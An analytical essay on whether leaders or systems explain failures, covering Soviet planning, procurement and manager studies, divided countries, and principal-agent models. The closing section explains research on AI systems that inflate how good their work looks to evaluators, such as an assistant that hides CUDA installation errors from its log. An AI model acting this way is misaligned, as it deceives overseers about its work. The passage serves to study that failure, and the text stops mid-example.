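Plans were drafts that party and state officials could change at any time. Managers called this interference "petty tutelage". Ordzhonikidze complained in 1930 that he received decree after decree without foundation, and that the senders must take him and his colleagues for idiots. About fifty years later, a defence contractor made much the same complaint to an interviewer. Stalin had been dead for decades by then, so his personality cannot fully explain the interference.

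Fixed rules might have limited the interference, but Gregory found very few. He describes the hierarchy as a "nested dictatorship", in which each official could overrule those below him and those above could overrule him. The ability to grant favours gave officials power, and rules that decided these matters for them would have taken some of it away.

Few rules existed to settle ordinary questions, so they went up to the Politburo, which considered about 3,000 issues a year. One meeting in March 1932 had 171 items on its agenda and 69 participants. Stalin spent about 1,700 hours in private meetings in 1934. In one letter to Molotov he called for two or three dozen staff of the finance ministry and the state bank to be shot, including ordinary cashiers, and gave his views on nickel coins and shoe imports from England. In September 1933 he told his colleagues that paperwork was piling up to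 his chest and that they should decide for themselves. A few weeks later he berated them for distributing tractors against his instructions.

Gregory attributes this overload to incentives. If Stalin could decide everything, his deputies were safest deciding nothing, because he could not then blame them for the result. Stalin clearly made the problem worse, since few rulers were as dangerous to disappoint. A milder leader could probably have persuaded his deputies to decide more. But he would still have had to settle many disputes between ministries that firms in a market economy would settle by outbidding one another.

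### Success indicators

A Soviet enterprise had to meet several targets, which might cover output, deliveries, costs and the range of goods. Gross output, measured in tons, metres or similar units, counted most, so managers concentrated on it and often neglected the rest. Gregory's essay for the Hoover Institution gives the standard examples. Factories whose nails were measured by weight made only heavy nails. Shoe factories with targets for the number of pairs made a single size and colour. Tractor factories short of their quota delivered tractors without engines, and customers accepted them for the spare parts.

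The nails and the shoes show that choosing a better unit was not enough. Targets set by weight encouraged heavy products, and targets set by number encouraged identical ones. A planner could add targets for size, colour and quality, but someone had to check each one, and managers would still favour those that mattered most for their bonuses. A customer in a shop can refuse shoes that don't fit, but Soviet customers often took what they could get, as the buyers of the tractors did, so the planner heard little from the people best placed to judge the goods.

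These stories show that the problem existed and why. They are weak evidence of its size, because people rarely tell stories about factories that made ordinary nails. The problem can't have been universal, since the Soviet Union could not have become a military superpower by producing only useless goods.

### Why the system worked at all

The economist Raymond Powell offered an explanation in 1977, arguing that planners could use information that matters less in market economies, such as petitions, complaints and emergency telephone calls. If a factory director rang to say that his production line would stop on Thursday without copper, the official learned that copper was scarce and where it was needed, without knowing its price. Officials who received thousands of such appeals could work out what had to be done at once and what could wait. Powell claimed only that these signals made the system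 workable, and Gregory calls this a theoretical hunch.

People throughout the hierarchy fixed problems with the plan as they went along, which fits this account. A great deal of business reached the Politburo, managers found their own supplies outside the plan, and a large "second economy" of unofficial trade provided much of what planners could not.

Appeals are a poor substitute for prices in one respect, because a buyer who offers more for copper has to pay more, whereas a director who exaggerates an emergency loses little unless someone catches him. The copper may therefore go to the most insistent director rather than the one who needs it most. Officials who knew their directors well could allow for exaggeration, so skilled overseers probably did make the system work better.

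In his review of Gregory's book, Boettke writes that the archives show people coping within an "inherently unworkable system". "Unworkable" is too strong for an economy that functioned for about sixty years. Gregory's evidence better supports the view that planning worked, at a high cost, because so many people departed from the plan.

### Allen's case for planning before 1970

Allen starts with growth figures from the economist Gur Ofer. The table gives average annual growth in percent. Productivity here means the output growth left after subtracting the contributions of labour, capital and land.

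| Period | Output (GNP) | Labour | Capital | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928–40 | 5.8 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 1.7 |
| 1950–60 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 9.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960–70 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| 1970–75 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| 1975–80 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 6.8 | −0.4 |
| 1980–85 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6.3 | −0.5 |

Allen compared growth in output per head in 56 countries between 1928 and 1970 and judged the Soviet Union arguably the second most successful, after Japan. He attributes the early growth to underemployed farm workers moving into industry. *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, Allen's summary of his book *Farm to Factory* (2003), reports simulations of what the economy would have produced in 1939 under other policies.

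He began with an imaginary economy in which firms hired workers only when it was profitable, and in which investment favoured consumer goods as it had in the 1920s. Its output in 1939 was 241 billion roubles, at 1937 prices. More investment in heavy industry raised this to 290 billion. Output targets and soft budget constraints, which led factories to hire workers whom profit-seeking firms would have turned away, raised it to 348 billion. Finally, he added the collectivisation of agriculture, in which the state forced peasants into collective farms and took their grain at low prices. This raised output by only 5%, to 365 billion. Actual output in 1939 was 345 billion.

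Allen concludes that collectivisation, Stalin's most murderous economic policy, added very little to growth. The simulation without collectivisation comes closer to the true figure than the one with it. The model misses actual output by about 6%, so it can't show whether an effect of 5% was real, but it suggests that the effect was small.

Reviewers doubted that the policies could be separated. The economic historian Mark Harrison, whose review the blog Nintil quotes, points out that soft budgets were already spreading in the late 1920s, when peasants could still sell freely. Shortages of industrial goods followed, and the peasants sold less food because there was little to buy with the money. Stalin then had to either give up control of industry or take control of the peasants as well. If Harrison is right, Allen's preferred combination of planned industry and free farming would not have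 lasted, and at least some of the coercion was inherent in the system.

Starting the comparison in 1928 also makes the Soviet record look too good, because war, revolution and civil war had left the economy far below its potential. Harrison and Andrei Markevich estimate that output per head was then about a quarter below the level implied by the pre-1913 trend, so some of the growth of the 1930s was recovery. Soviet growth looks much less impressive in Nintil's comparison starting in 1937. Economists also disagree about whether the policies were worthwhile. Broadstreet's *What Did Stalinist Industrialization Accomplish?* contrasts Allen's book with far less favourable work by Anton Cheremukhin and colleagues, who found that productivity fell in both industry and agriculture during the main years of Stalin's industrialization drive.

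### Allen's case against the leaders after 1970

Output growth fell from 5.2% a year in the 1960s to 3.7% in the early 1970s, and productivity stopped growing. Managers had the same reasons to avoid innovation before 1970 as after. Following the economists William Easterly and Stanley Fischer, Allen therefore argues that long-standing institutions cannot explain such an abrupt slowdown.

He also has to answer a rival explanation that involves neither bad leaders nor bad institutions. Weitzman, who later modelled the ratchet effect, estimated in 1970 that the Soviet economy had unusual difficulty replacing workers with machines. If so, growth was bound to slow once the spare farm workers had found jobs, because new machines would stand idle for lack of workers. A simple model built on this estimate comes within 10% of actual Soviet output per head in 1989.

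Allen rejects the claim that machines could not easily replace workers in Soviet factories, based on a comparison with Japan. Both countries invested a rising share of their output, reaching 35% in the Soviet Union and 38% in Japan by 1989. Japanese output per head rose from about two thirds of the Soviet level in 1950 to two and a half times the Soviet level in 1989. Allen sees no technical reason why replacing workers with machines should have been so much harder in the Soviet Union. He thinks it only appears so in the statistics because the leadership bought a great deal of machinery that produced almost nothing.

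Steel is his main example. Between 1960 and 1985 Japan quadrupled its output, largely by building nine new mills on big coastal sites, with an average capacity of 9 million tons a year. The Soviet Union followed a similar policy at first, building eight large mills on open land in the 1960s and 1970s that provided five eighths of the growth in its steel output between 1960 and 1980. But it also spent more and more on rebuilding old works, many of them too small to be efficient and too cramped to expand. Existing plants' share of the industry's investment rose from 60% in 1970 to 80% in the following decade. Between 1975 and 1985 the industry's capital grew by 55%, its workforce by 9% and its output by only 10%, so each unit of capital produced about 29% less.

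More investment went to Siberia. As the accessible mines and oilfields in the European part of the country ran down, the leadership insisted on replacing them with domestic sources, however remote. Between 1975 and 1985, the coal industry's capital grew by 62%, but its output grew by only 4%. Energy's share of industrial investment rose from 28% to 39%. Japan, which had few minerals of its own, bought them wherever they were cheapest. The Soviet Union could also have used less energy. In 1980 it consumed almost twice as much per dollar of output as the average rich country and nearly 30% more than Canada, which also has a cold climate.

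Allen's third complaint is that the arms race drew the best researchers and equipment away from civilian industry. If this diversion caused the whole fall in productivity growth, it would account for more than half of the slowdown, though he later calls this an upper bound. The evidence for this complaint is weaker. Nintil cites estimates that the share of research spending on defence and space fell between 1960 and the early 1970s and did not rise again before 1977. The military may still have taken the best people. But Vladimir Kontorovich, whose counts of new civilian machines Allen relies on, also blamed managers who had no use for innovations, which is the institutional explanation Allen wants to play down.

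### Whether better leaders would have invested better

Allen says the plans "were implemented; the problem was that they did not make sense". According to Nintil's account of his review, Gregory agrees that managers carried out bad plans, but thinks the plans were bad because the system could not gather the information needed for good ones. The two economists disagree mainly about why the leaders chose as they did.

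The argument from timing is weaker than it looks, because an unchanged design can start to fail when the job changes. In the 1930s the leaders wanted more steel, more machines and more people in factories, and an inspector could see whether a new mill existed. By the 1970s they had to decide which old mills to close and where to save labour and fuel, which required accurate knowledge of costs and capacity. The system had never been good at providing this, but for forty years that had mattered less. Harrison makes a related argument in *Are Command Economies Unstable?* (2003), that a dictator can sustain a command economy only while output covers both the producer's effort and the cost of monitoring him. Adverse trends in these costs can bring the system down without any change in its design.

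Some of Allen's own evidence supports Gregory. Planners could not monitor changes in the capacity of rebuilt plants and had no objective standard for how many workers such a plant needed, so managers hoarded machines and labour to help meet future targets. In one group of plants that received money for rebuilding in the early 1970s, the workforce grew by 18%. Attempts to save energy failed partly because most factories, farms and homes had no meters. A more intelligent Politburo would have lacked the same information until it had spent years collecting it.

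Other evidence supports Allen. Gosplan's own studies found that adding capacity cost 55% more at an old steelworks than on a new site. If those studies reached the leadership in time, the leaders ignored the most important fact. They could also have ordered the meters. Allen thinks they did not because building an industry to make them would have taken too long to interest politicians who wanted quick results. Both look like failures of judgement, though a leader might have needed unusual courage to act on Gosplan's figures when the ministries all wanted money for their existing plants.

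Concentrated control made the initial mistake larger, whatever its cause. Suppose each decision-maker has a 30% chance of choosing a bad investment. If one board decides for a whole industry, there is a 30% chance that the entire industry goes wrong. If ten firms decide independently, three will choose badly on average, but the chance that all ten do is about 6 in a million. The average share of bad choices is the same in both cases, but the three firms have seven competitors whose better results expose the mistake, and they may lose money until they change course. Real firms copy one another, so the contrast is less sharp in practice, but a Soviet steel ministry had no domestic rival.

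Allen comes close to accepting this. He suggests that the greatest virtue of markets may be that no one person has to run the whole economy and solve every new problem. That concedes a good deal to Gregory. Bad judgement can explain why Soviet leaders began to rebuild old steelworks, but they continued for more than a decade, at great expense, partly because the system hid the results from them and left nobody able to prove them wrong.

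### The treadmill of reforms

Soviet leaders knew that planning worked badly and tried repeatedly to improve it. Nikita Khrushchev moved control of industry from ministries to regional councils in 1957, and his successors reversed this in 1965. That same year, a reform under Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin gave enterprises fewer targets and put more weight on sales and profit, but many of the old controls returned over the following years. A 1979 decree introduced another measure of output, meant to reward enterprises for the value they added themselves. That year the economist Gertrude Schroeder described the Soviet economy as being on a "treadmill of reforms", a phrase that Gregory borrows.

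This series of reforms is evidence against the idea that the Soviet Union merely lacked leaders who recognised the problem. It is weaker evidence that no leader could have solved it. The reforms before the late 1980s changed the targets or the offices that issued them, while the state continued to own industry, set output plans and cover losses. Those features depended on one another. As Gregory explains in his essay for the Hoover Institution, one factory's output was another's input, so closing a bankrupt supplier would have stopped its customers from meeting their own plans. The state could therefore tell managers to pursue profit, but it could not let unprofitable factories fail. The leaders may have given up too soon each time, but each of them would have met the same resistance from the ministries, whose power the reforms threatened and whose cooperation they needed.

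Mikhail Gorbachev went much further, and the system collapsed. In an earlier essay for the Hoover Institution, Gregory dates the end of central control to September 1988, when Gorbachev disbanded the Central Committee departments that supervised the branches of industry. That left the economy with neither a means of central command nor a working market to replace it.

The case against the leader is stronger here. *The Destruction of the Soviet Economic System* (Ellman and Kontorovich, 1998) draws on accounts by insiders who had been economic advisers and decision-makers in the government and influential institutes (Patterson, *Fall of the Soviet Economy*, 2001). According to Gregory, the interviews support the conclusion that most Soviet officials thought the old system could have continued, though with slow growth. Former officials may be inclined to think well of the system they served.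 But if they were right, the slowdown and the collapse had different causes. The economy's design could explain why growth fell to 2% a year, while Gorbachev's choices in response to the slowdown would explain why the collapse came when it did.

### What a single case can establish

Historians cannot compare the Soviet Union with a country that had the same factories but different leaders, or the same leaders but a different economic system. Allen used simulations to make up for this, but they can only show what follows from his assumptions. Nintil describes another attempt, by Easterly and Fischer, who used data from many countries to estimate how fast a country with Soviet levels of schooling and investment should have grown between 1960 and 1989. Their estimate was 4.7% a year, about twice the actual rate. The gap of more than two percentage points includes the effects of everything unusual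 about the Soviet Union, and the calculation does not separate the effect of the planners from the effect of planning.

A single case can still rule out sweeping claims. Sixty years of Soviet history disprove the idea that a planned economy cannot function at all. A single case can also establish that a particular mechanism existed, since the Soviet archives document producers hiding their capacity and deputies passing decisions upwards. These documents rarely show how much harm a mechanism did, because no file records, for example, what the steel industry would have produced if its managers had told the truth.

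Comparing industries within the Soviet Union helps a little more. Electricity generation and steel had the same leaders and planning system, yet between 1975 and 1985 productivity rose by 8% in electricity generation and fell by 12% in steel. Allen attributes the difference to the steel industry's exhausted mines and its greater spending on old plants. So neither planning nor Brezhnev's leadership harmed every industry equally. But because the leaders and the system were the same in both industries, the comparison cannot separate their effects. That requires cases in which only the leaders or only the system changed.

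## Comparisons where people or structure changed separately

Khrushchev's 1957 reform, which his successors reversed in 1965, changed how Moscow managed industry but kept state ownership and central planning. The Communist Party still chose the officials, so the reform comes fairly close to a change of structure without a change of people.

### Khrushchev's regional councils

Khrushchev abolished the ministries that had each run one branch of industry nationwide, and handed their factories to 105 regional councils, 68 of them in Russia. The party leader in each region gained most. He had always answered to Moscow for the harvest. Now he also answered for industry, and he could appoint factory directors without consulting a ministry.

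One aim was to make regional leaders compete. Moscow could hardly tell which of the heads of the steel and textile industries was doing better, because their jobs were so different. Regional leaders do more similar work, so the centre can judge each against the others, which economists call yardstick competition. But a leader can also improve his position by making his neighbours do badly, especially if they depend on his region's deliveries.

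Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *M-form hierarchy with poorly-diversified divisions*, tested these ideas on the regions of Soviet Russia from 1951 to 1967. They first checked whether Moscow judged leaders by their regions' growth. For each year, they scored every leader 1 for a promotion, −1 for a demotion and 0 for staying at the same level, then related the scores to industrial growth. They controlled for lasting differences between regions and for changes that affected the whole country in a given year.

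Outside the reform years, industrial growth made no detectable difference to a leader's career. During the reform, growth that was 4 percentage points faster raised the leader's score by about 0.04. Markevich and Zhuravskaya interpret this as raising the chance of promotion by 5 points and lowering the chance of demotion by 5 points. Those figures look too large, because the average score equals the chance of promotion minus the chance of demotion, so the two changes should add up to about 4 points. A combined change of 4 points is still sizeable, since only about 5% of leaders were promoted and 6% demoted in a typical year.

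To see whether these incentives produced growth, Markevich and Zhuravskaya next measured how widely each region spread its workers over 34 sectors, using one minus the sum of the squared employment shares. A region with all its workers in one sector would score 0, and one with ten equal sectors would score 0.9. The actual scores ran from 0.78, equivalent to between four and five equal sectors, to 0.94, equivalent to about seventeen.

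Diversified regions did better under the reform. A region one standard deviation more diversified than another gained about half a percentage point of annual growth relative to it, or 3.2 points over the whole reform. This is modest compared with official industrial growth of nearly 10% a year. The reform seems to have raised growth in the most diversified 45% of regions and lowered it in the rest, but this estimate is rougher because it compares different years, when other things were also changing.

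The archives contain examples of leaders harming neighbouring regions. In 1960 Tataria refused to cooperate with Bashkiria in exploiting oilfields on their shared border, which raised Bashkiria's costs. Councils also diverted money from projects that served several regions to purely local ones, and investment without Moscow's authorisation doubled. Unlike diversified regions, specialised ones often could not manage when their neighbours failed to cooperate.

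The growth figures may not be entirely reliable, since leaders whose careers depended on growth had more reason to exaggerate it. But exaggeration would explain the gap only if leaders of diversified regions exaggerated more than others, and there is no obvious reason they would have.

### How far the same leaders stayed

Khrushchev did not begin the reform by replacing the regional leaders en masse. About 11.6% of them were promoted or demoted in an average reform year, compared with 10.9% over the whole period from 1951 to 1967. Even at the reform-year rate, though, only about four in ten leaders would go seven years without being promoted or demoted. Altogether, 237 people held the posts, which numbered about 69 in an average year, and only one region kept the same leader throughout.

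Markevich and Zhuravskaya track regions over time rather than individual leaders, so some of the change in growth could come from new appointments. *Career Concerns in a Political Hierarchy*, a working paper on the same reform, found that leaders appointed during it responded better to the new incentives, apparently because they learned the new rules more easily. The paper found no increase in average growth.

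Leaders' personal connections may have mattered too. During the reform, regions of average diversification grew about one percentage point a year faster if their leader had attended the Higher Party School in Moscow. The school taught mainly ideology, so Markevich and Zhuravskaya suspect that its graduates benefited from knowing one another and agreed not to damage one another's regions. Attendance made no clear difference outside the reform years, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that graduates were more capable. If they are right, having friends in neighbouring regions helped leaders only when the structure changed.

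### When two overseers exchange offices

Researchers can also keep the offices as they are and follow people who move between them. Suppose Anna reviews the work of AI systems in the north office and catches 70 of every 100 errors, while Ben does the same job in the south office and catches 40. The gap could be due to Anna's skill, the north office's better equipment, or both.

They swap offices, and the next year Anna catches 50 errors in the south while Ben catches 60 in the north. Anna catches 10 more than Ben in either office, and each reviewer catches 20 more in the north than in the south. The difference between reviewers therefore accounts for 10 of the original 30-error gap, and the difference between offices accounts for the other 20.

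Suppose that Anna catches only 40 in the south, with the other three figures unchanged. She still catches 10 more than Ben in the north, but no more than him in the south. Perhaps reviewers in the south office don't see the evidence that she is good at spotting. This is an interaction, like the one in the earlier example of the 100 harmful outputs. A calculation that adds a reviewer effect to an office effect would average the differences, giving Anna an advantage of 5 and the north an advantage of 25, and a manager could not use either figure to predict what would happen if Anna moved south.

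A single exchange can't show whether an interaction exists. The same four figures would appear if Anna were 5 better than Ben everywhere and the errors became harder to spot in the second year, so that both reviewers caught 5 fewer. A researcher needs more reviewers and exchanges at different times to tell these explanations apart.

### Sixteen million Russian purchases

Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, applied this method to 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies. Schools, hospitals and ministries buy goods through electronic auctions, and each works with a procurement official who helps prepare the auction and directs the review of bids. The official may be an employee or come from an outside agency. The official's job is to pay as little as possible for a specified product, so the price is a reasonable measure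 of their performance.

For purchase i, made by official b for organisation j, the model is:

log price = α_b + ψ_j + X_iβ + ε_i

Here α_b is the official's effect, ψ_j is the organisation's effect, X_iβ stands for the controls (including the product, quantity and month), and ε_i is the residual. Because the price is in logarithms, an effect of 0.1 means a price about 10% higher, whatever the product costs.

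If an official and a hospital worked only with each other, nobody could separate the official's effect on prices (α) from the hospital's (ψ). Adding 0.1 to α and subtracting 0.1 from ψ would leave the predicted prices unchanged. But if the hospital changes officials, ψ stays the same, so the change in price, after allowing for the controls, measures the difference between the two officials' values of α. Similarly, when one official buys for two hospitals, the difference in price measures the difference between their values of ψ. Two officials who have never served the same hospital can still be compared through other officials who link them by a chain of shared hospitals.

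In the Russian data, officials worked with 5.2 organisations on average, and organisations with 4.8 officials. Best and colleagues used the wording of the contracts to sort purchases into narrow product categories, so that they could compare prices for similar products. They then looked at 65,000 occasions when an organisation changed officials. They ranked these officials by the prices they had paid for other organisations, so the ranking did not depend on the purchases under study. When an organisation moved from an official in the most expensive quarter to one in the cheapest quarter, prices fell by 18%, and a move in the other direction raised them by a similar amount.

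Best and colleagues report that officials and organisations together account for 39% of the variation in prices, officials alone for 21%, and organisations alone for 26%. These percentages are ratios of standard deviations. The combined effects have a standard deviation of 0.49, against 1.28 for log prices of the same product in the same month. Statisticians more often compare variances, which are the squares of standard deviations, and by that measure the combined share is about 15%. Officials contribute about 4 percentage points of this and organisations about 7. The remaining 3 or so arise because effective officials tend to work with effective organisations.

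Even a small share of the variance can involve a lot of money. According to Best and colleagues, raising the worst quarter of officials to the level of the 75th percentile would save 4.6% of spending. Doing the same for organisations as well would save 12% to 14%, or roughly 10 billion dollars a year.

The split between officials and organisations only roughly matches the split between competence and structure. Officials receive a flat salary in every case the researchers know of, so differences in bonuses are unlikely to explain why some pay less. An official's effect may still reflect honesty and effort as well as skill, although regional measures of corruption were poor predictors of that effect. The organisation's effect covers everything that stays when the official leaves, including the colleagues who write the technical specifications, so it partly reflects those colleagues' competence.

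### The same rule under different officials

Best and colleagues also studied a rule that favoured Russian-made goods. It applied only if at least one bidder offered Russian goods and another offered foreign ones. If a bidder with foreign goods won, the state paid only 85% of the winning bid. The government published a new list of protected products in May or June each year from 2011 to 2014, so the researchers could compare listed and unlisted products before and after publication.

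On average, the rule had little effect on prices. It cut them by 12% under the least effective quarter of officials and by 0.7% under the most effective quarter, and some of the most effective officials paid more under it.

The likely explanation is that ineffective officials deter bidders. They may demand large deposits, write confusing documents or reject applicants over minor details. When an orphanage in Saratov needed winter boots, the official disqualified a firm for not stating the height of the sole and heel. The orphanage received only two bids and paid almost the maximum price. With so little competition, a rule that improves Russian firms' chances can bring in new bidders and lower prices. A good official already attracts plenty of bidders, so the rule mainly discourages foreign bidders or makes them bid less competitively.

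Competence and structure interact here, because the rule's effect depends on how competent the officials are. A government would conclude that the rule was useless or harmful if it tested it only on its best officials, but would want it everywhere if it tested it only on its worst. The researchers did not find the same pattern when they compared effective and ineffective organisations, so it is specific to officials.

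### Managers in Italy and Chile

Italy's social security agency offers a similar comparison for managers, who oversee staff rather than purchases. In *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector*, Fenizia (2022) followed managers as they moved between offices that process claims for pensions, unemployment insurance and other benefits. She measured productivity as claims processed per worker, giving more weight to complicated claims. The offices follow the same rules and do the same work, so they are unusually easy to compare.

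A manager one standard deviation better than average raised an office's productivity by 10%. Differences between managers explained 9% of the variation in productivity, and lasting differences between offices explained about three times as much. The agency tended to send its best managers to its least productive offices, perhaps to reduce inequality between them. Sending them to the largest and most productive offices instead would raise total output by at least 6.9%. A 10% improvement means 2,000 extra claims in an office that processes 20,000, but 500 in one that processes 5,000.

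Fenizia traces most of the gain to older workers retiring when a better manager took over. Managers could not fire anyone, and a hiring freeze limited recruitment. But they could give the more prestigious and better-paid tasks to productive junior staff, and anecdotes suggest that some senior workers then chose to leave. The office maintained its output and quality with fewer people.

This makes the division between manager and office less clear. When a good manager changes the workforce, their skill becomes part of the office's structure, and the next manager, who inherits it, may seem better than they are.

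Otero and Muñoz (2022), in *Managers and Public Hospital Performance*, studied a reform in Chile that changed how public hospitals selected their chief executives and raised the executives' pay. Hospital mortality fell by about 8%. The financial incentives did not explain the improvement. The fall in deaths came from hospitals where younger executives who had studied management replaced older doctors without management training. The structural change worked because the new selection process replaced executives who lacked competence.

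### Who moves, and how often

These comparisons would be most convincing if people were assigned to offices at random. Italy comes close in its main offices, where an anti-corruption law requires managers to move every five years. The rule doesn't cover managers of local branches, and there are too few main offices to study on their own. The managers who moved were also younger than the rest, and more likely to be male and to have a degree.

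The method does not require moves to be random. Good officials may even prefer good organisations, because the model estimates the effects of both. But the estimates become unreliable if people move to places that particularly suit them, or just as an office is already improving. Fenizia looked for both patterns and found neither. In Russia, switching to an official who obtained lower prices saved about as much as the opposite switch cost. This is reassuring, because the savings would be larger than the increases if organisations chose officials who suited them unusually well.

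A shortage of moves is harder to overcome. If no one moves between two groups of organisations, even indirectly, nobody can tell which group is better. The Russian data fall into 616 such groups. *Optimal Estimation of Two-Way Effects under Limited Mobility* (2025) explains that when only a few movers connect two groups, losing a handful of them could break the connection.

Weak connections also make people and organisations look more different than they are, because random errors in the estimates add to the apparent spread. *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* (2026) warns that this bias can be substantial even in very large datasets. It recommends removing more and more movers from the data and checking how the results change. In the Russian study, three of the four estimation methods suggested that effective officials tended to work for ineffective organisations. The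 researchers' preferred method, which corrects for related errors in the two sets of estimates, suggested the opposite.

The standard model also leaves out interactions between people and organisations. *TWICE* (2026), a study of wages, used a more flexible method and found that these interactions accounted for 7.3% of the variance. This share is modest, but the effect could be much larger for a particular person in a particular job.

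Even perfect data on moves would not reveal a flaw that every office shares, so a small office effect doesn't show that the structure works well. If Anna and Ben had each caught 20 fewer errors in both offices, the reviewer effect would still be 10 and the office effect 20. All the larger Russian purchases follow one federal law, and if that law raised every price by a fifth, the estimated differences between organisations would not change. Exchanging reviewers between AI monitoring teams would also not reveal the harm from a misleading summary that every team relied on.

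### Divided countries

Finding a flaw that runs through a whole system requires comparing it with another system. The division of Germany and Korea after the Second World War allowed such a comparison, because people who shared a language and centuries of history came to live under different economic systems. East Germany and North Korea adopted central planning, while West Germany and South Korea kept private ownership and markets. By the end of the 1980s, both planned economies were much poorer than their market counterparts.

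The halves of each country were different from the start, which could explain some of the later gap between them. Japan, which ruled Korea until 1945, had built most of the country's heavy industry and power stations in the north, while the south had more of the good farmland. This difference can't easily explain why the north ended up poorer, since it gave the north an industrial head start. Both halves of Germany had important industrial regions, but the east depended on the west for hard coal and steel. The Soviet Union then dismantled many East German factories as reparations, while West Germany received American aid.

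Migration widened the gap, as roughly three million people, many of them young and skilled, left East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Some of this loss should be counted as an effect of the system, because people were leaving partly to escape it. But the workers who remained were no longer a fair match for those in the west.

The division of Germany and Korea changed leaders and systems at the same time, which is a more basic obstacle to separating their effects. East Germany had different leaders from West Germany as well as a different economy, and its leaders needed Soviet approval. North Korea has had only three rulers, all from the same family, so there is almost no evidence of how its economy would have fared under anyone else. South Korea also resembled the North in some ways. Park Chung-hee, who ruled from 1961 to 1979, was an authoritarian who used five-year plans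 and directed credit to favoured industries. But South Korean firms were privately owned, and many had to sell to foreign customers who could refuse poor goods.

The comparison counts strongly against the idea that German or Korean culture caused the poor results, but it is less useful for deciding how much to blame the rulers. By many estimates, North Korea was at least as rich per head as the South until around 1970, and Allen's view is that Soviet planning also worked well until then. Kim Il-sung ruled North Korea from its foundation in 1948 until his death in 1994, and central planning lasted throughout, so the timing of the North's falling behind favours neither explanation.

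## Mathematical models of supervising an agent that knows more

Historians can't observe how North Korea's economy would have done under a flawless planner. In a mathematical model, though, one can assume that the overseer reasons perfectly, or hold the overseer's beliefs fixed, and work out what losses the arrangement still causes. Weitzman did this for planners who raise targets after good results. Other models cover overseers who can measure, describe or see only part of what the agent does.

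### Rewarding what can be measured

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites their work among models in which agents who optimise measurable proxies move away from what the principal wants.

For example, suppose an employee works 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how he divides his time between two tasks. He answers customers' questions, which his employer can count, and keeps the firm's manual accurate, which she can't measure. The value of each task is the square root of the hours he spends on it, so each additional hour on a task adds less than the one before. If he spends 20 hours on each, the total value is √20 + √20, or about 8.9.

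If she pays a large bonus for every question answered, he spends all 40 hours on questions and the total falls to √40, or about 6.3. The bonus may also persuade him to work longer, but he would have to spend 80 hours a week on questions to bring the total back to 8.9. She therefore does better to pay no bonus, even though she loses the extra effort. A cleverer employer would face the same choice until she found a way to measure the work on the manual.

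An AI developer has no direct equivalent of the fixed salary, because reinforcement learning uses the reward to shape the system's behaviour. The nearest equivalent may be to stop training early.

### Leaving things out of the objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a related model for AI. A human wants more of several features of the world but can include only some of them in the objective he gives a robot. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. The robot keeps increasing its score on that objective for as long as it can.

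Their main theorem gives conditions under which this must end badly. The central condition is that any large enough change to the world leads to a state that is either physically impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach it is compact, meaning closed and bounded. At least one feature missing from the objective must also be able to fall far enough. The human's utility then eventually falls below any given level, whichever features he included in the objective and whatever route the robot takes.

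Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about the sum of four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four features cannot add up to more than 100. If revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, the total is 16. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the system's objective. As the system raises these two together, the total rises to 20, when all four features are at 5. It then falls to about 14, when revenue and engagement are at 7.1 and the other two are at zero.

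The human in this model can rank any two states of the world correctly, and his only limitation is that he cannot write down the whole ranking. A wiser human would therefore do no better under the same arrangement, but a different arrangement can help.

One change makes the robot keep every unmentioned feature constant, so any gain on the objective is a real gain. In the example, this is safe but useless, because no attention is left over and the total stays at 16. Another change lets the human revise the objective at regular intervals, but this guarantees him steady gains only if the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for him to react. If the robot might waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

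Combining the two changes leads to the best possible state if returns diminish in the usual way. The human first mentions only revenue and diversity, and the robot brings both to 5 while leaving the rest alone, which raises the total from 16 to 18. The human then mentions engagement and well-being, and the robot does the same with those, which raises the total to 20. The robot's part is the difficult one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of features.

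### Feedback from evaluators who see part of the work

Earlier theory of RLHF assumed that evaluators see everything an AI system did before they choose which of two attempts they prefer. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, dropped that assumption. Training then favours whatever looks best to the evaluator, and for any behaviour:

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

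Suppose training settles on a behaviour that looks better than the best one but is actually worse. The formula leaves only two explanations, which may both apply: the evaluator overestimates it more, or underestimates it less. Lang and colleagues define two failures accordingly:

- Deceptive inflation: compared with the best behaviour, the chosen one increases the average overestimate and looks better.
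- Overjustification: compared with the best behaviour, the chosen one reduces the average underestimate but has a lower true value.

They prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever training selects behaviour that differs in this way from the truly best behaviour. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same record. Neither definition requires the AI system to intend anything.

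In the paper's main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can stop after installing the drivers, try to install CUDA with errors shown, or try with a command that hides errors. Stopping is worth 1, a successful installation 11, a visible failure −4 and, in this version, a hidden failure −5. If the log shows nothing after the driver installation, the assistant has either stopped or hidden a failure.

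The calculation makes these assumptions about the evaluator:

- She knows what each outcome is worth and considers only explanations that fit the log.
- When the log goes blank, she assigns a fixed probability to a hidden failure. It does not change as the assistant's behaviour changes.
- She rates each record by its expected value under these beliefs, and chooses the record she rates higher more reliably as the difference grows.

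If CUDA installs successfully half the time and she thinks a blank log has a 50% chance of concealing a failure, she values a blank log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. She values trying the installation with errors hidden at 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, although its true value is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3. The table also covers a case where CUDA succeeds 10% of the time and she thinks a blank log has a 90% chance of concealing a failure.

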